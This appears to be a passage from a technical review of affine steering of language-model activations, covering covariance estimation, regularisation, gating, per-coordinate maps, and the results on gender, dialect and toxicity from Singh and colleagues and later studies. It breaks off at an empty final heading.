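*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses 250 samples per steering vector by default, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. In this Gaussian example, estimating a covariance correction as precisely as a mean difference from 250 texts per class would take about 256,000 texts per class. Real activations may require fewer texts. If nearly all of the variance lies in k directions and is spread evenly among them, the covariance correction needs only about (k + 1)/4 times as many texts as the mean difference.

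Noise in the estimated covariances matters most when the true covariances are almost the same, as they may be for distinctions within one kind of text. Shifting the mean is then nearly the right map, and most of what W* adds may be noise. This won't show up in the texts used for fitting, because without regularisation W* gives their steered activations exactly the target's sample covariance, however inaccurate that estimate is. The engineer has to check the map on held-out texts.

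### Error bounds

Flamary and colleagues proved the first bound on the error of the estimated map T̂. They measure the error by the average distance between T̂(h) and T(h) over the source class, where T uses the true means and covariances. The bound depends on the *effective rank* of each covariance, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. The effective rank is d for a round cloud and close to 1 for a cloud that varies almost entirely along one line. If r₁ and r₂ are the effective ranks and n is the smaller of n₁ and n₂, then with probability at least 1 − e^−t − 1/n₁

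E‖T(h) − T̂(h)‖ ≤ K √r₁ · max(√(r₁/n₁), √(r₂/n₂), √(t/n), t/n).

K is a constant, and t is any positive number. The theorem assumes that both distributions have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, that all eigenvalues of both covariances lie between fixed positive constants c and C, that n₁ ≥ d, and that n₂ is at least a constant multiple of r₂. The classes don't have to be Gaussian. The bound compares T̂ with T and doesn't measure how close T comes to the target class.

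The error in the estimated map shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts. For unrestricted nonlinear maps, Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error of order n^(−1/d), so at d = 768 halving the error could take 2^768 times as many samples.

They call their rate dimension-free, but this refers only to the exponent of n. If every eigenvalue is between c and C, the effective rank is at least dc/C, so it grows in proportion to d. The bound is then of order d/√n, the same as the error in the Gaussian example. The eigenvalue condition is also demanding for activations. K must depend on c and C because the map involves the inverse of Σ₁, so a few directions with tiny variance are enough to make K large.

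In simulations with 2, 10 and 100 coordinates, the error fell at the predicted rate. Flamary and colleagues then took images of handwritten digits as the source class and blurred versions of such images as the target. Each image has 784 pixels, about as many as a BERT activation has coordinates. The estimated map was poor when there were fewer images than pixels, even with regularisation, and reached the predicted rate from about 1,000 images per class. A map restricted to applying one filter across the whole image reached that rate from about 10 images per class. This restriction suited the problem because the blur was such a filter, which the researchers knew in advance. Nobody knows of a comparable restriction for toxic and harmless text.

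### Three ways to regularise

The simplest remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, εI, to both covariances, which makes every eigenvalue at least ε. Madar, Oren and Avidan (2026), in *Texture Interpolation as Texton Matching*, fitted the same map to image texture features with 384 coordinates and used ε = 10⁻⁴. Each of their feature vectors is a weighted sum of about 101 fixed vectors, so the covariance is singular however many feature vectors they collect. Flamary and colleagues used a variant, (1 − α)Σ + αI, with α = 10⁻⁶ for the digit images.

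A tiny ε makes the inverse exist but doesn't make it reliable. Suppose one coordinate is constant across the source texts, has variance 1 across the target texts, and is uncorrelated with the other coordinates. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the map multiplies deviations in this coordinate by √(1.0001/0.0001), or about 100. A new toxic text that deviates from the source mean by 0.5 in this coordinate would end up about 50 standard deviations from the target mean.

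A milder version of the problem occurs whenever the two samples span different directions. Suppose the source sample varies only along one line and the target sample only along another, with equal variance, and the lines meet at an angle θ. As ε goes to zero, the largest factor by which the map stretches any deviation approaches (1 + sin θ)/cos θ, which is 2.4 at 45 degrees and 11.4 at 80 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, if activations scatter evenly in all directions, the spans of two samples of 500 texts typically meet at about 70 degrees, where the factor is 5.7.

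A larger ε prevents such stretching but also suppresses real differences between the classes. As ε grows, both covariances approach the same multiple of the identity and the map approaches the mean shift. The right ε depends on the scale of the activations, which may differ from layer to layer.

*Shrinkage* avoids the problem of scale by blending each covariance with a round one that has the same total variance. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that describe objects missing from the image, uses the formula

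Σ ← (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ (tr Σ / k) I + εI,

where k is the number of coordinates and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage. The approach comes from Ledoit and Wolf, who in 2004 showed how to choose ρ from the data. The steered class no longer gets the target's covariance exactly. The next table shows the effect for Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4), with ε = 0.

| ρ | Matrix of the map | Covariance of the steered source class |
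|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(0.50, 2.00) | diag(1.00, 4.00) |
| 0.1 | diag(0.55, 1.83) | diag(1.19, 3.35) |
| 0.5 | diag(0.73, 1.36) | diag(2.15, 1.86) |
| 1 | diag(1.00, 1.00) | diag(4.00, 1.00) |

At ρ = 1, both covariances are multiples of the identity. Abdullaev and colleagues derive that the map's matrix is then (σ₂/σ₁)I, where σ₂/σ₁ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio is 1 here because the total variances are equal. Full shrinkage therefore leaves the mean shift and one common scale, which is the same edit that reduces the expected bias by neighbours to zero.

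The third remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The engineer keeps k of these directions and fits the map in the space they span. Singh and colleagues used PCA to reduce Llama 2's activations from 4,096 coordinates to 768 for the biography experiments.

This worked because a newly trained classifier was the only thing that used the reduced activations. During generation, the next layer of the model needs all d coordinates. The engineer can put the result back by adding the correction to the original activation. If U is the d × k matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, and W_k is the k × k version of W*, then

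T(h) = h + (μ₂ − μ₁) + U(W_k − I)Uᵀ(h − μ₁).

This map matches the means in all d coordinates but the covariance only within the k chosen directions. The covariances among the other directions, and between them and the chosen ones, may still differ, so a quadratic classifier may still beat a constant guess. PCA also ranks directions by variance, so it may leave out a low-variance direction in which the classes differ most.

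### Deciding which activations to steer

Singh and colleagues' theory assumes a function that returns the true class of every text. Without it, the engineer has to estimate the class from the activation. Applying T to every activation would also move the target class, shifting its mean from μ₂ to μ₂ + W*(μ₂ − μ₁). For toxicity, they found that steering every activation badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text.

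In the biography experiments they trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict gender from the activation. It was right for 96.8 percent of the biographies in the development set. For text generation they used a simpler rule, which steers h if it lies closer to μ₁ than to μ₂. They report that it controlled generation better than trained classifiers did. The rule is linear and costs one inner product per token, since it amounts to steering whenever

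(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀh < ½(‖μ₂‖² − ‖μ₁‖²).

Gate errors break the guarantee that the means are equal. Suppose the steering is a pure shift, and the gate misses a fraction m of the source class and wrongly steers a fraction f of the target class. The source mean then stops short of μ₂ by m(μ₂ − μ₁), and the target mean moves past μ₂ by f(μ₂ − μ₁). The gap between them is exactly (m + f)(μ₂ − μ₁), whichever activations the gate gets wrong. If the gender classifier made errors at the same rate for men and women, 6.4 percent of the original difference in means would remain.

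Consider a one-coordinate example in which both classes are Gaussian with variance 1, and the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 3. The nearer-mean rule adds 3 to every activation below 1.5 and misclassifies 6.7 percent of each class. After steering, the source mean is 2.80, the target mean is 3.20, and both variances have fallen to 0.78. The rule also creates a jump at the boundary, since an activation at 1.4 moves to 4.4 while one at 1.6 stays where it is.

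With W*, the gap left by gate errors depends on which activations the gate misses, so it has no equally simple formula. The nearer-mean rule also relies entirely on the difference in means. If the classes have equal means and differ only in covariance, every activation is equally far from both means, and the rule can't separate the classes. Separating them would require a gate that uses squares and products of coordinates, like the quadratic predictors that covariance matching protects against.

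To reduce toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues steer a coordinate only if its value lies within the range observed in the source texts. They leave other values unchanged because a map estimated from a few hundred texts is least reliable at the extremes. They don't gate steering by class, so harmless activations within the range also move. To induce a concept, they steer every value.

### Partial strength

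An engineer may want to go only part of the way. The usual formula is

T_λ(h) = (1 − λ)h + λT(h),

which leaves activations unchanged at λ = 0 and applies the whole map at λ = 1. *Steering by Influence* writes the same thing as the activation plus a fraction of its displacement. For W*, the matrix becomes (1 − λ)I + λW*, so the stretching factors along its axes move evenly from 1 to their final values. Every activation travels a fraction λ of its full displacement, and the average squared change is λ² times that of the full map.

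With Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4), half strength gives the matrix diag(0.75, 1.5) and the covariance diag(2.25, 2.25), which is also the common covariance that QLEACE gives both classes. The total variance falls from 5 to 4.5 because the standard deviations, rather than the variances, change linearly with strength. Below full strength, a gap of (1 − λ)(μ₂ − μ₁) remains between the steered and target means, so linear classifiers can still beat a constant guess.

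Rodríguez and colleagues contrast λ with the strength parameter of most additive methods, which multiplies the steering vector and has no natural upper limit. They steered a language model toward football as it continued "Once upon a time". At λ = 0 it wrote about an old man in a forest, at λ = 0.5 about a woman who loved to play soccer, and at λ = 1 about the history of watching football. Going beyond λ = 1 is riskier with a matrix than with a shift. If W* halves the spread along some axis, λ = 2 removes all variation along it, and larger values mirror the class along it.

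### Matching one coordinate at a time

Matching each coordinate separately avoids the covariance matrix. In *Linear-AcT*, Rodríguez and colleagues' method, each coordinate gets its own scale ω and shift β. They take n source texts and n target texts, sort the values of the coordinate in each class from smallest to largest, and pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. In one dimension this pairing is the optimal transport. They then fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares:

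ω = Σᵢ ãᵢ b̃ᵢ / Σᵢ ãᵢ², β = m_b − ω m_a,

where ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the sorted source and target values minus their means m_a and m_b.

The scale ω equals r·σ₂/σ₁, where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If both classes have the same shape in that coordinate, r is 1 and ω is the ratio of standard deviations, which is W* in one dimension. Otherwise r is smaller and the steered class has less variance than the target. In the earlier single-coordinate example, with source values of 1 and −9 and target values of −1 and 9, W* = 1 and the map does nothing. The correlation between the sorted values is only 1/9, so Linear-AcT shrinks the spread of the source class to a ninth. Its line fits the optimal pairing as closely as a line can, but it does not match the variances. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations in current models mostly have a single peak, so r should usually be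 closer to 1.

Estimating two numbers per coordinate takes few texts. With 250 texts per class and a roughly Gaussian coordinate, the typical error in the ratio of standard deviations is about 6 percent, regardless of the number of coordinates. The table compares the options at d = 4,096.

| Map | Variances and covariances to estimate per class | Fewest texts per class for an invertible estimate | Multiplications per token |
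|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One scale and shift per coordinate | 4,096 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Mean shift, with covariance matched in 768 directions | 295,296 | 769 | 6.3 million |
| Full map with W* | 8,390,656 | 4,097 | 16.8 million |

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, keep one scale and one shift per coordinate but train them at all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, places a map after each chosen layer. For every coordinate at every layer, it measures the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the steered source values and the target values from the unedited model. Gradient descent reduces the sum of these distances. This adjusts each map for its effect on all later layers, whereas Linear-AcT fits each layer without regard to later ones. An optional penalty pushes scales toward 1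 and shifts toward 0, so that most coordinates stay unedited. For toxicity, they used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and 1,000 training steps. A covariance matrix from 32 texts has rank at most 31, so estimating W* would not be feasible with so little data.

*Steering by Influence* also uses a separate map for each coordinate, so that steering takes little compute at run time. It gives more weight to the target texts that most influence the model's handling of the concept, as estimated from the model's training loss. The weighting can range from equal weights to all the weight on a single text. Concentrating the weight on fewer texts is workable when estimating two numbers per coordinate, but it would worsen the shortage of data for a full covariance matrix.

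Treating coordinates separately ignores their correlations. Suppose that both classes have variance 1 in each of two coordinates, but the coordinates have correlation +0.8 in the source class and −0.8 in the target class:

Σ₁ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], Σ₂ = [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].

The variances already match, so for Gaussian classes the method scales every coordinate by 1 and reduces to a mean shift. After the shift, the source class is still stretched along the rising diagonal and the target class along the falling one. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that labels a point "source" whenever its two deviations from the mean have the same sign is right 79.5 percent of the time.

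The full map corrects this. Along the rising diagonal, the variance is 1.8 in the source class and 0.2 in the target class, so W* multiplies deviations by √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3. Along the falling diagonal the variances are reversed and the factor is 3. In the original coordinates this gives

W* = [[5/3, −4/3], [−4/3, 5/3]].

The map sends a deviation of (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3) and a deviation of (1, −1) to (3, −3). Afterward, the two classes have the same distribution, so the classifier is right half the time.

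Here an engineer could get the same result with two scales by first rotating the coordinates onto the diagonals. Such a rotation always exists because W* is symmetric and only stretches or squeezes along perpendicular axes. Along each axis, W* scales by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. But the engineer still has to estimate both full covariances to find the axes.

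## Results on gender and dialect bias in classifiers

Singh and colleagues compared the full map with a mean shift on two classification tasks. On biographies, the full map cut a measure of gender bias by 40 to 58 percent, depending on the language model, while the mean shift cut it by 3 to 44 percent. On tweets in two dialects, the full map did no better than the mean shift.

### The TPR gap

In the biographies task, the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it recognises. The *TPR gap* is the difference in this rate between men and women. Singh and colleagues compute it from the classifier's probabilities. For profession y,

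gap(y) = E[p(y | h) | man, y] − E[p(y | h) | woman, y],

where p(y | h) is the probability that the classifier gives to y, and each average runs over people who really have that profession. If male surgeons get an average probability of 0.80 for "surgeon" and female surgeons get 0.65, the gap is 0.15. The root mean square combines the K = 28 professions into one number:

TPR_RMS = √[(gap(y₁)² + … + gap(y_K)²) / K].

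Squaring the gaps stops those in opposite directions from cancelling out. But an RMS gap of 0.085 could mean a gap of 0.085 in every profession, or a gap of 0.45 in one profession and none in the other 27. The RMS also weights every profession equally, however few people work in it.

### Gender and profession

The activations come from the last layer of BERT-base, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and PCA reduces Llama 2's to 768 coordinates. The gate picks out the men, with 96.8 percent accuracy on development biographies, and the map moves their activations onto the women's class. Singh's thesis lists a regularisation term of 10⁻⁵ for the bias experiments. The researchers train a logistic regression to predict professions after the edit, so the classifier can adapt to the edited activations.

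They also tested LEACE and a post-processing method by Xian, Yin and Zhao (2023) based on a relaxed form of the optimal transport distance. The post-processing method has a setting that trades accuracy against bias, and they chose the value with the largest effect on the gap. This method did not converge on Llama 2.

| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2: gap | Llama 2: accuracy |
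|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% | 0.112 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

The full map leaves the smallest gap for every model. It lowers accuracy by 1.4 points on BERT, 1.6 on GPT-2 and 0.3 on Llama 2. Its accuracy is 1.0 to 1.4 points lower than mean matching's on all three. LEACE and mean matching leave nearly the same gaps, which makes sense because both equalise the class means but not the covariances.

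Covariances matter even to a linear classifier such as logistic regression, because its probabilities depend on the spread of the scores as well as their average. Suppose a classifier predicts "surgeon" whenever a score is above 0. The scores are Gaussian with mean 1 for both female and male surgeons, but the standard deviation is 1 for the women and 2 for the men. The classifier then correctly labels 84 percent of the women and 69 percent of the men. A mean shift can't correct this. The full map can, but not reliably, because it matches the covariance of all men to that of all women rather than matching them within each profession.

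The table has no error bars, and Singh's thesis reprints it unchanged. On Llama 2, LEACE raised accuracy by 0.9 points, although it only removes a direction from the activations and so can't give a linear classifier new information. The gain probably comes from how the classifier trained or generalised, so accuracy differences of about a point don't mean much.

The improvements in the TPR gap over mean matching are 0.048, 0.024 and 0.054 for the three models, which are large relative to the gaps. But the models processed the same biographies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate datasets would be.

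### Nearest neighbours

Singh and colleagues also checked whether biographies still cluster by gender after steering. They plotted the cosine similarity between activations for every pair among 2,000 men's and 2,000 women's biographies. In the unedited Llama 2 activations, biographies of the same gender were visibly more similar. The mean shift and the full map disrupted this pattern to a similar degree.

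A more exact test compared the two maps by counting how many of the nearest neighbours, up to 128, had the same gender for each of 1,000 random biographies. The full map reduced same-gender neighbours more than the mean shift did. With 128 neighbours, about 52 percent shared the gender, which the researchers call the chance rate because 52 percent of the biographies are men's. But that is the chance rate only for a man's biography. Two random biographies share a gender 0.52² + 0.48² = 50.1 percent of the time, so the result is slightly above chance.

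The paper's proposition on the expected bias by neighbours doesn't cover nearest neighbours or angles, so this test adds evidence that the proposition doesn't provide. However, the 52 percent figure comes from the largest neighbourhood tested, and averaging over 128 neighbours can hide clustering among the closest few.

### Dialect and sentiment

The second task uses tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected in 2016. A logistic regression on Llama 2's last hidden state predicts whether a tweet is positive or negative. The labels come automatically from the emojis in the tweets.

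Singh and colleagues followed a 2018 design by Elazar and Goldberg that varies how strongly dialect and sentiment are correlated. Every subset of the data has equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, but p, the share of AAE tweets that are positive, varies. The share of SAE tweets that are positive is therefore 1 − p. At p = 0.5, dialect carries no information about sentiment, and at p = 0.95, a classifier using only dialect would be right 95 percent of the time. The map moves SAE activations onto the AAE class.

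| p | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean matching | Gap: mean and covariance | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean matching | Accuracy: mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 85.7% | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
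| 0.70 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 86.3% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 88.8% | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Without steering, the gap triples as dialect and sentiment become more strongly associated. Steering nearly removes this dependency up to p = 0.90, but both maps leave their largest gaps at p = 0.95, so Singh and colleagues overstate the result when they write that steering removes it completely.

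Mean matching leaves a smaller gap than the full map in seven of the ten subsets and a larger one in the other three. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The gap after mean matching also varies with no trend, going from 0.041 to 0.014 to 0.024 and later from 0.009 to 0.043. Differences of 0.02 between the two maps are no larger than these changes. The full map is never more accurate than mean matching.

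The accuracies in the paper's main text differ from those in its appendix, which the table above uses. In the main text, accuracy fell from 75.9 to 75.1 percent at p = 0.5, and to 63.5 percent at p = 0.95. In the appendix, accuracy starts at 84.5 percent for p = 0.5 and ends at 64.7 percent for p = 0.95. Singh's thesis repeats both sets of numbers. In both sets, the loss is small when dialect and sentiment are independent and large when they are not.

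Some of the lost accuracy came from using dialect as a clue to sentiment, which the edit is meant to prevent. But accuracy at p = 0.95 falls to 64.7 percent, far below the 84.5 percent that the classifier reaches when dialect gives no clue to sentiment, so the edit must also have damaged the information about sentiment.

A simple model shows how. Suppose that the average activation of positive tweets differs from that of negative tweets by a vector s, and that AAE differs from SAE by a vector d, whatever the sentiment. The mean of the AAE class then exceeds the mean of the SAE class by

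d + (2p − 1)s,

and mean matching adds this whole vector to every SAE tweet. At p = 0.95, a negative SAE tweet moves by d + 0.9s, which puts it almost exactly where the positive AAE tweets are. Averaged over both dialects, the difference between positive and negative tweets after the edit is

[1 − (2p − 1)²] s.

This is s at p = 0.5, 0.75s at p = 0.75 and 0.19s at p = 0.95. Matching the covariance doesn't help, because it also treats sentiment as part of the difference between the dialects. Estimating the means from data in which dialect and sentiment are independent could avoid the problem, but that requires sentiment labels.

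### Why covariance helped with gender and not with dialect

Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two tasks. One possible reason is that the mean shift left less for the full map to correct on the dialect task. The shift cut the gap by an average of 71 percent across the ten dialect subsets, but on the biographies by only 9 percent for BERT and 3 percent for Llama 2. The full map's advantage over the shift was smallest for GPT-2, where the shift cut the gap by 44 percent.

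The design of the dialect experiment may also matter. In the simple model above, the share of positive tweets is p in the AAE class and 1 − p in the SAE class, so sentiment adds the same term, p(1 − p)ssᵀ, to both covariances. The two dialects can therefore differ in how common positive tweets are without differing in covariance along s. Men and women, by contrast, have different mixes of 28 professions, which will generally produce different covariances in the directions that the profession classifier uses. A logistic regression with 28 labels can also depend on up to 27 directions, while one with two labels depends on only one.

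Estimation error is another possible explanation. The 2024 paper mentions reducing Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions only for the biographies. If the researchers fitted the dialect map in all 4,096 dimensions, it would have been much noisier, which would be consistent with the map being slightly less accurate than the shift in nine of the ten subsets. Testing these explanations would require a dialect experiment with reduced dimensions and a gender experiment with only two professions in mirrored proportions.

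### What the TPR gap leaves out

A TPR gap can close because the classifier gets better for the group it served worse, or because it gets worse for the other group. If the rate for male surgeons falls from 0.80 to 0.65 while the rate for female surgeons stays at 0.65, the gap disappears without any benefit to women. The published tables don't give the rates for men and women separately. Accuracy fell by one to two points, which limits how much of this can have happened across the whole dataset, but the drop within a small profession could be much larger.

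The gap also covers only people who have a given profession. It doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly assigns a profession to men or to women, or whether it recommends both for a job at the same rate. The method needs a gate that predicts each person's gender, so if the gate misclassifies a woman as a man, she gets the edit fitted to men.

Singh and colleagues warn that shifting activations in one direction could reinforce existing biases, and they urge caution in real use. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", since an attribute may be entangled with content the task needs, and erasing too little can create a false sense of protection. They also note that the dialect labels in the tweet data stand in for race and were not self-reported.

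### Turning edited activations back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, used the map to write counterfactual biographies, which are meant to show how a man's biography would read if its subject were a woman, or the reverse. They encoded each biography as a vector with GTR-base, a text-embedding model, applied the map, and converted the result back to text with a method by Morris and co-workers (2023). In that method, one language model drafts a text from the vector. A second model then compares the draft's vector with the desired one and revises the draft, a step repeated 20 times here.

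Five native English speakers rated the generated texts. After the map from women to men, they took the subject for a man in 82 percent of the texts, compared with 3 percent of the originals. After the map from men to women, they took the subject for a woman in 86 percent, compared with 10 percent of the originals. LEACE should leave gender undetermined, but when it was applied to women's biographies, raters took the subject for a man in 66 percent of the texts, up from 11 percent, and found the gender unclear in only 8 percent. This is likely because English biographies need pronouns, so the text generator has to specify a gender even when the activation doesn't contain one.

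The raters found the original texts more readable than the versions changed from female to male, but showed no significant preference between the originals and the versions changed from male to female. The generator itself also changes details such as numbers and places, so some differences are not caused by the map.

The map's other effects are clearest in the vocabulary of the new texts. The researchers counted words in about 14,500 short biographies and compared the counts with those from texts that had gone through the same conversion without an edit. Changing men to women made "ms", "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "enterprise", "prof" and "hardware" less common. It also often replaced a doctor's "Dr." with "Ms". Changing women to men made "developer" and "managers" more common. These changes occur because the map gives men's biographies the average activation of all women's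 biographies, which reflects the jobs and topics common among women as well as gender itself.

A stronger variant, MiMiC+, adds twice the mean difference to the map's output. (The published formula has the sign reversed, which would push activations back toward the source.) MiMiC+ inserted stereotypes that weren't in the original text. In one example, a male lawyer became a woman whose practice covered spousal care and child custody.

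Avitan and colleagues then added the counterfactuals to the training data of a profession classifier built on RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Converted to a vector and back, no edit | 81.52 | 13.69 |
| Originals without gender words such as pronouns | 85.33 | 11.22 |
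| Originals plus LEACE texts | 86.59 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 10.59 |

The MiMiC texts reduced the gap by 15 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The researchers write that training on the added texts is fairer than deleting gender words, but this holds only for MiMiC+, because deletion reduced the gap by 21 percent, more than the MiMiC or LEACE texts did. The paper also lacks a classifier trained on the originals plus the unedited conversions, which would show how much of the improvement comes from having twice as much text. It reports spreads across runs of 0.02 or less for most entries, but it isn't clear whether these are in percentage points or fractions. As a fraction, 0.02 would be 2 points, about as large as the effect of the MiMiC texts.

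### Newer models and classifiers already in use

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a nonlinear eraser and tested it on the biographies with BERT, GPT-2 and two models from 2024, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. The eraser is a network that turns an activation into a new vector with as little information about gender as possible. A second network must be able to rebuild the activation from that vector and the gender label, so the vector has to keep everything else. New classifiers trained on the BERT vectors predicted gender correctly about 56 percent of the time, which the researchers call approximately chance, and profession about 74 percent of the time. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, they were correct about 63 percent of the time for gender and 81 percent for profession.

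This comparison includes other erasure methods but not the full map, which the researchers use as a baseline for steering. It therefore doesn't show whether the full map's advantage on the TPR gap holds for newer models.

The 2024 gains on biographies may also depend on training the classifier after the edit, which lets its weights adjust to the edited activations. The weights of a classifier already in use fit the unedited activations. W* stretches some directions and squeezes others, which can change that classifier's scores for every profession, and an organisation that wants to correct it may not be able to retrain it.

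## Results on toxic text generation

On GPT-2 large, Singh and colleagues found that the full map reduced toxic output more than the mean shift, but also made the text less fluent, in about the same proportion. Applying the full map to every activation reduced toxicity further but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Later studies on newer models compared shifts, coordinate-by-coordinate maps and cluster methods, and left the full map out of their main toxicity tables.

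### The GPT-2 experiment

After fitting both maps to labelled comments, Singh and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from the non-toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and co-workers published in 2020. GPT-2 large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. At each step, the researchers edited the last hidden layer's activation only if the nearer-mean gate assigned it to the toxic class. Google's Perspective API then estimated the probability that a person would find each continuation toxic.

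The *expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. It measures how bad the worst output is likely to be, so it rises with the number of continuations. Singh and colleagues also report a toxic share, which is almost certainly the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5, the usual definition. They describe it as the share of all continuations that score above 0.5, but if a quarter of GPT-2's continuations were toxic and spread evenly over the prompts, nearly every prompt would have at least one, and the average maximum would be above 0.5 instead of 0.39.

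Matching the Mean and Covariance of Activations in Affine Steering measures fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. It uses GPT-2 XL, a larger model, to compute the perplexity of the generated text. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. The table compares the two maps with six other methods.

| Method | What it needs | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity of output |
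|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| PPLM | gradients at each step | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| GeDi | a second model at each step | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.12 |
| UDDIA | optimisation during generation | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.83 |
| Goodtriever | lookups in stored text at each step | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 |
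| DExperts | two extra fine-tuned models | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |
| Mean matching | one vector and a gate | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | one matrix, one vector and a gate | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

The mean shift lowered the expected maximum toxicity by 15 percent and the toxic share by 36 percent. The full map lowered them by 26 percent and 64 percent, respectively. It did about as well as DAPT, which continues training the model on non-toxic text.

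UDDIA, Goodtriever and DExperts all produced text that was both less toxic and more fluent than either map's. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their maps fall short of the best methods, but argue that the others need fine-tuning or gradients at run time. This isn't true of Goodtriever, which retrieves similar passages from stores of toxic and non-toxic text. Even so, both maps need much less computation than Goodtriever's lookups or the extra models in DExperts.

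In one sample from the paper's appendix, the unsteered model wrote that a football player screamed an obscenity at his former coach, while the steered model wrote that he thanked the coach for his teaching. Another steered sample ended by repeating the word "science" three times. The full map also lowered the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens from 0.58 to 0.54, while the mean shift left it at 0.58.

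A continuation with a low toxicity score can still be harmful. One prompt mentioned recordings of two Liberal operatives. The unsteered model continued it with a quoted insult about Donald Trump. The steered model continued it with a claim that Transparency International Australia had found widespread misconduct in a political party's offices. The steered continuation contains no rude words, but it is a made-up accusation against a real party, attributed to a real organisation.

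### A better map or a stronger edit

The mean shift raised the perplexity of the output by 3.3 and lowered the toxic share by 9 percentage points, so perplexity rose by 0.37 per point. The full map raised perplexity by 6.0 and lowered the toxic share by 16 points, a rise of 0.38 per point. For each 0.01 reduction in expected maximum toxicity, perplexity rose by 0.56 with the mean shift and 0.60 with the full map.

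The full affine map may have had more effect than the mean shift only because it changed the activations more. Multiplying the mean-shift vector by a factor above 1 would probably also lower toxicity further and reduce fluency somewhat. Singh and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from their table whether matching the covariance adds anything that a stronger mean shift wouldn't.

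Their ablation without a gate is a partial test, because removing the gate also strengthens the edit. For this ablation, they measure side effects by the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Edit | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift, gated | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
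| Full map, gated | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift, every activation | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Full map, every activation | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

The mean shift without a gate, which adds one vector everywhere and requires no covariance estimate, reduced toxicity about as much as the full map with a gate. Its expected maximum toxicity was slightly lower and its toxic share slightly higher. It degraded performance on WikiText less, but its output was less fluent.

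Without a gate, the full map reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.17, the lowest of any method in either table. Singh and colleagues call this the strongest mitigation, though DExperts has a lower toxic share (0.02 against 0.03). They left the result out of their main comparison because perplexity on WikiText rose from 22.6 to 54.0, and they want steering to leave harmless text almost unchanged.

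### Where the damage comes from

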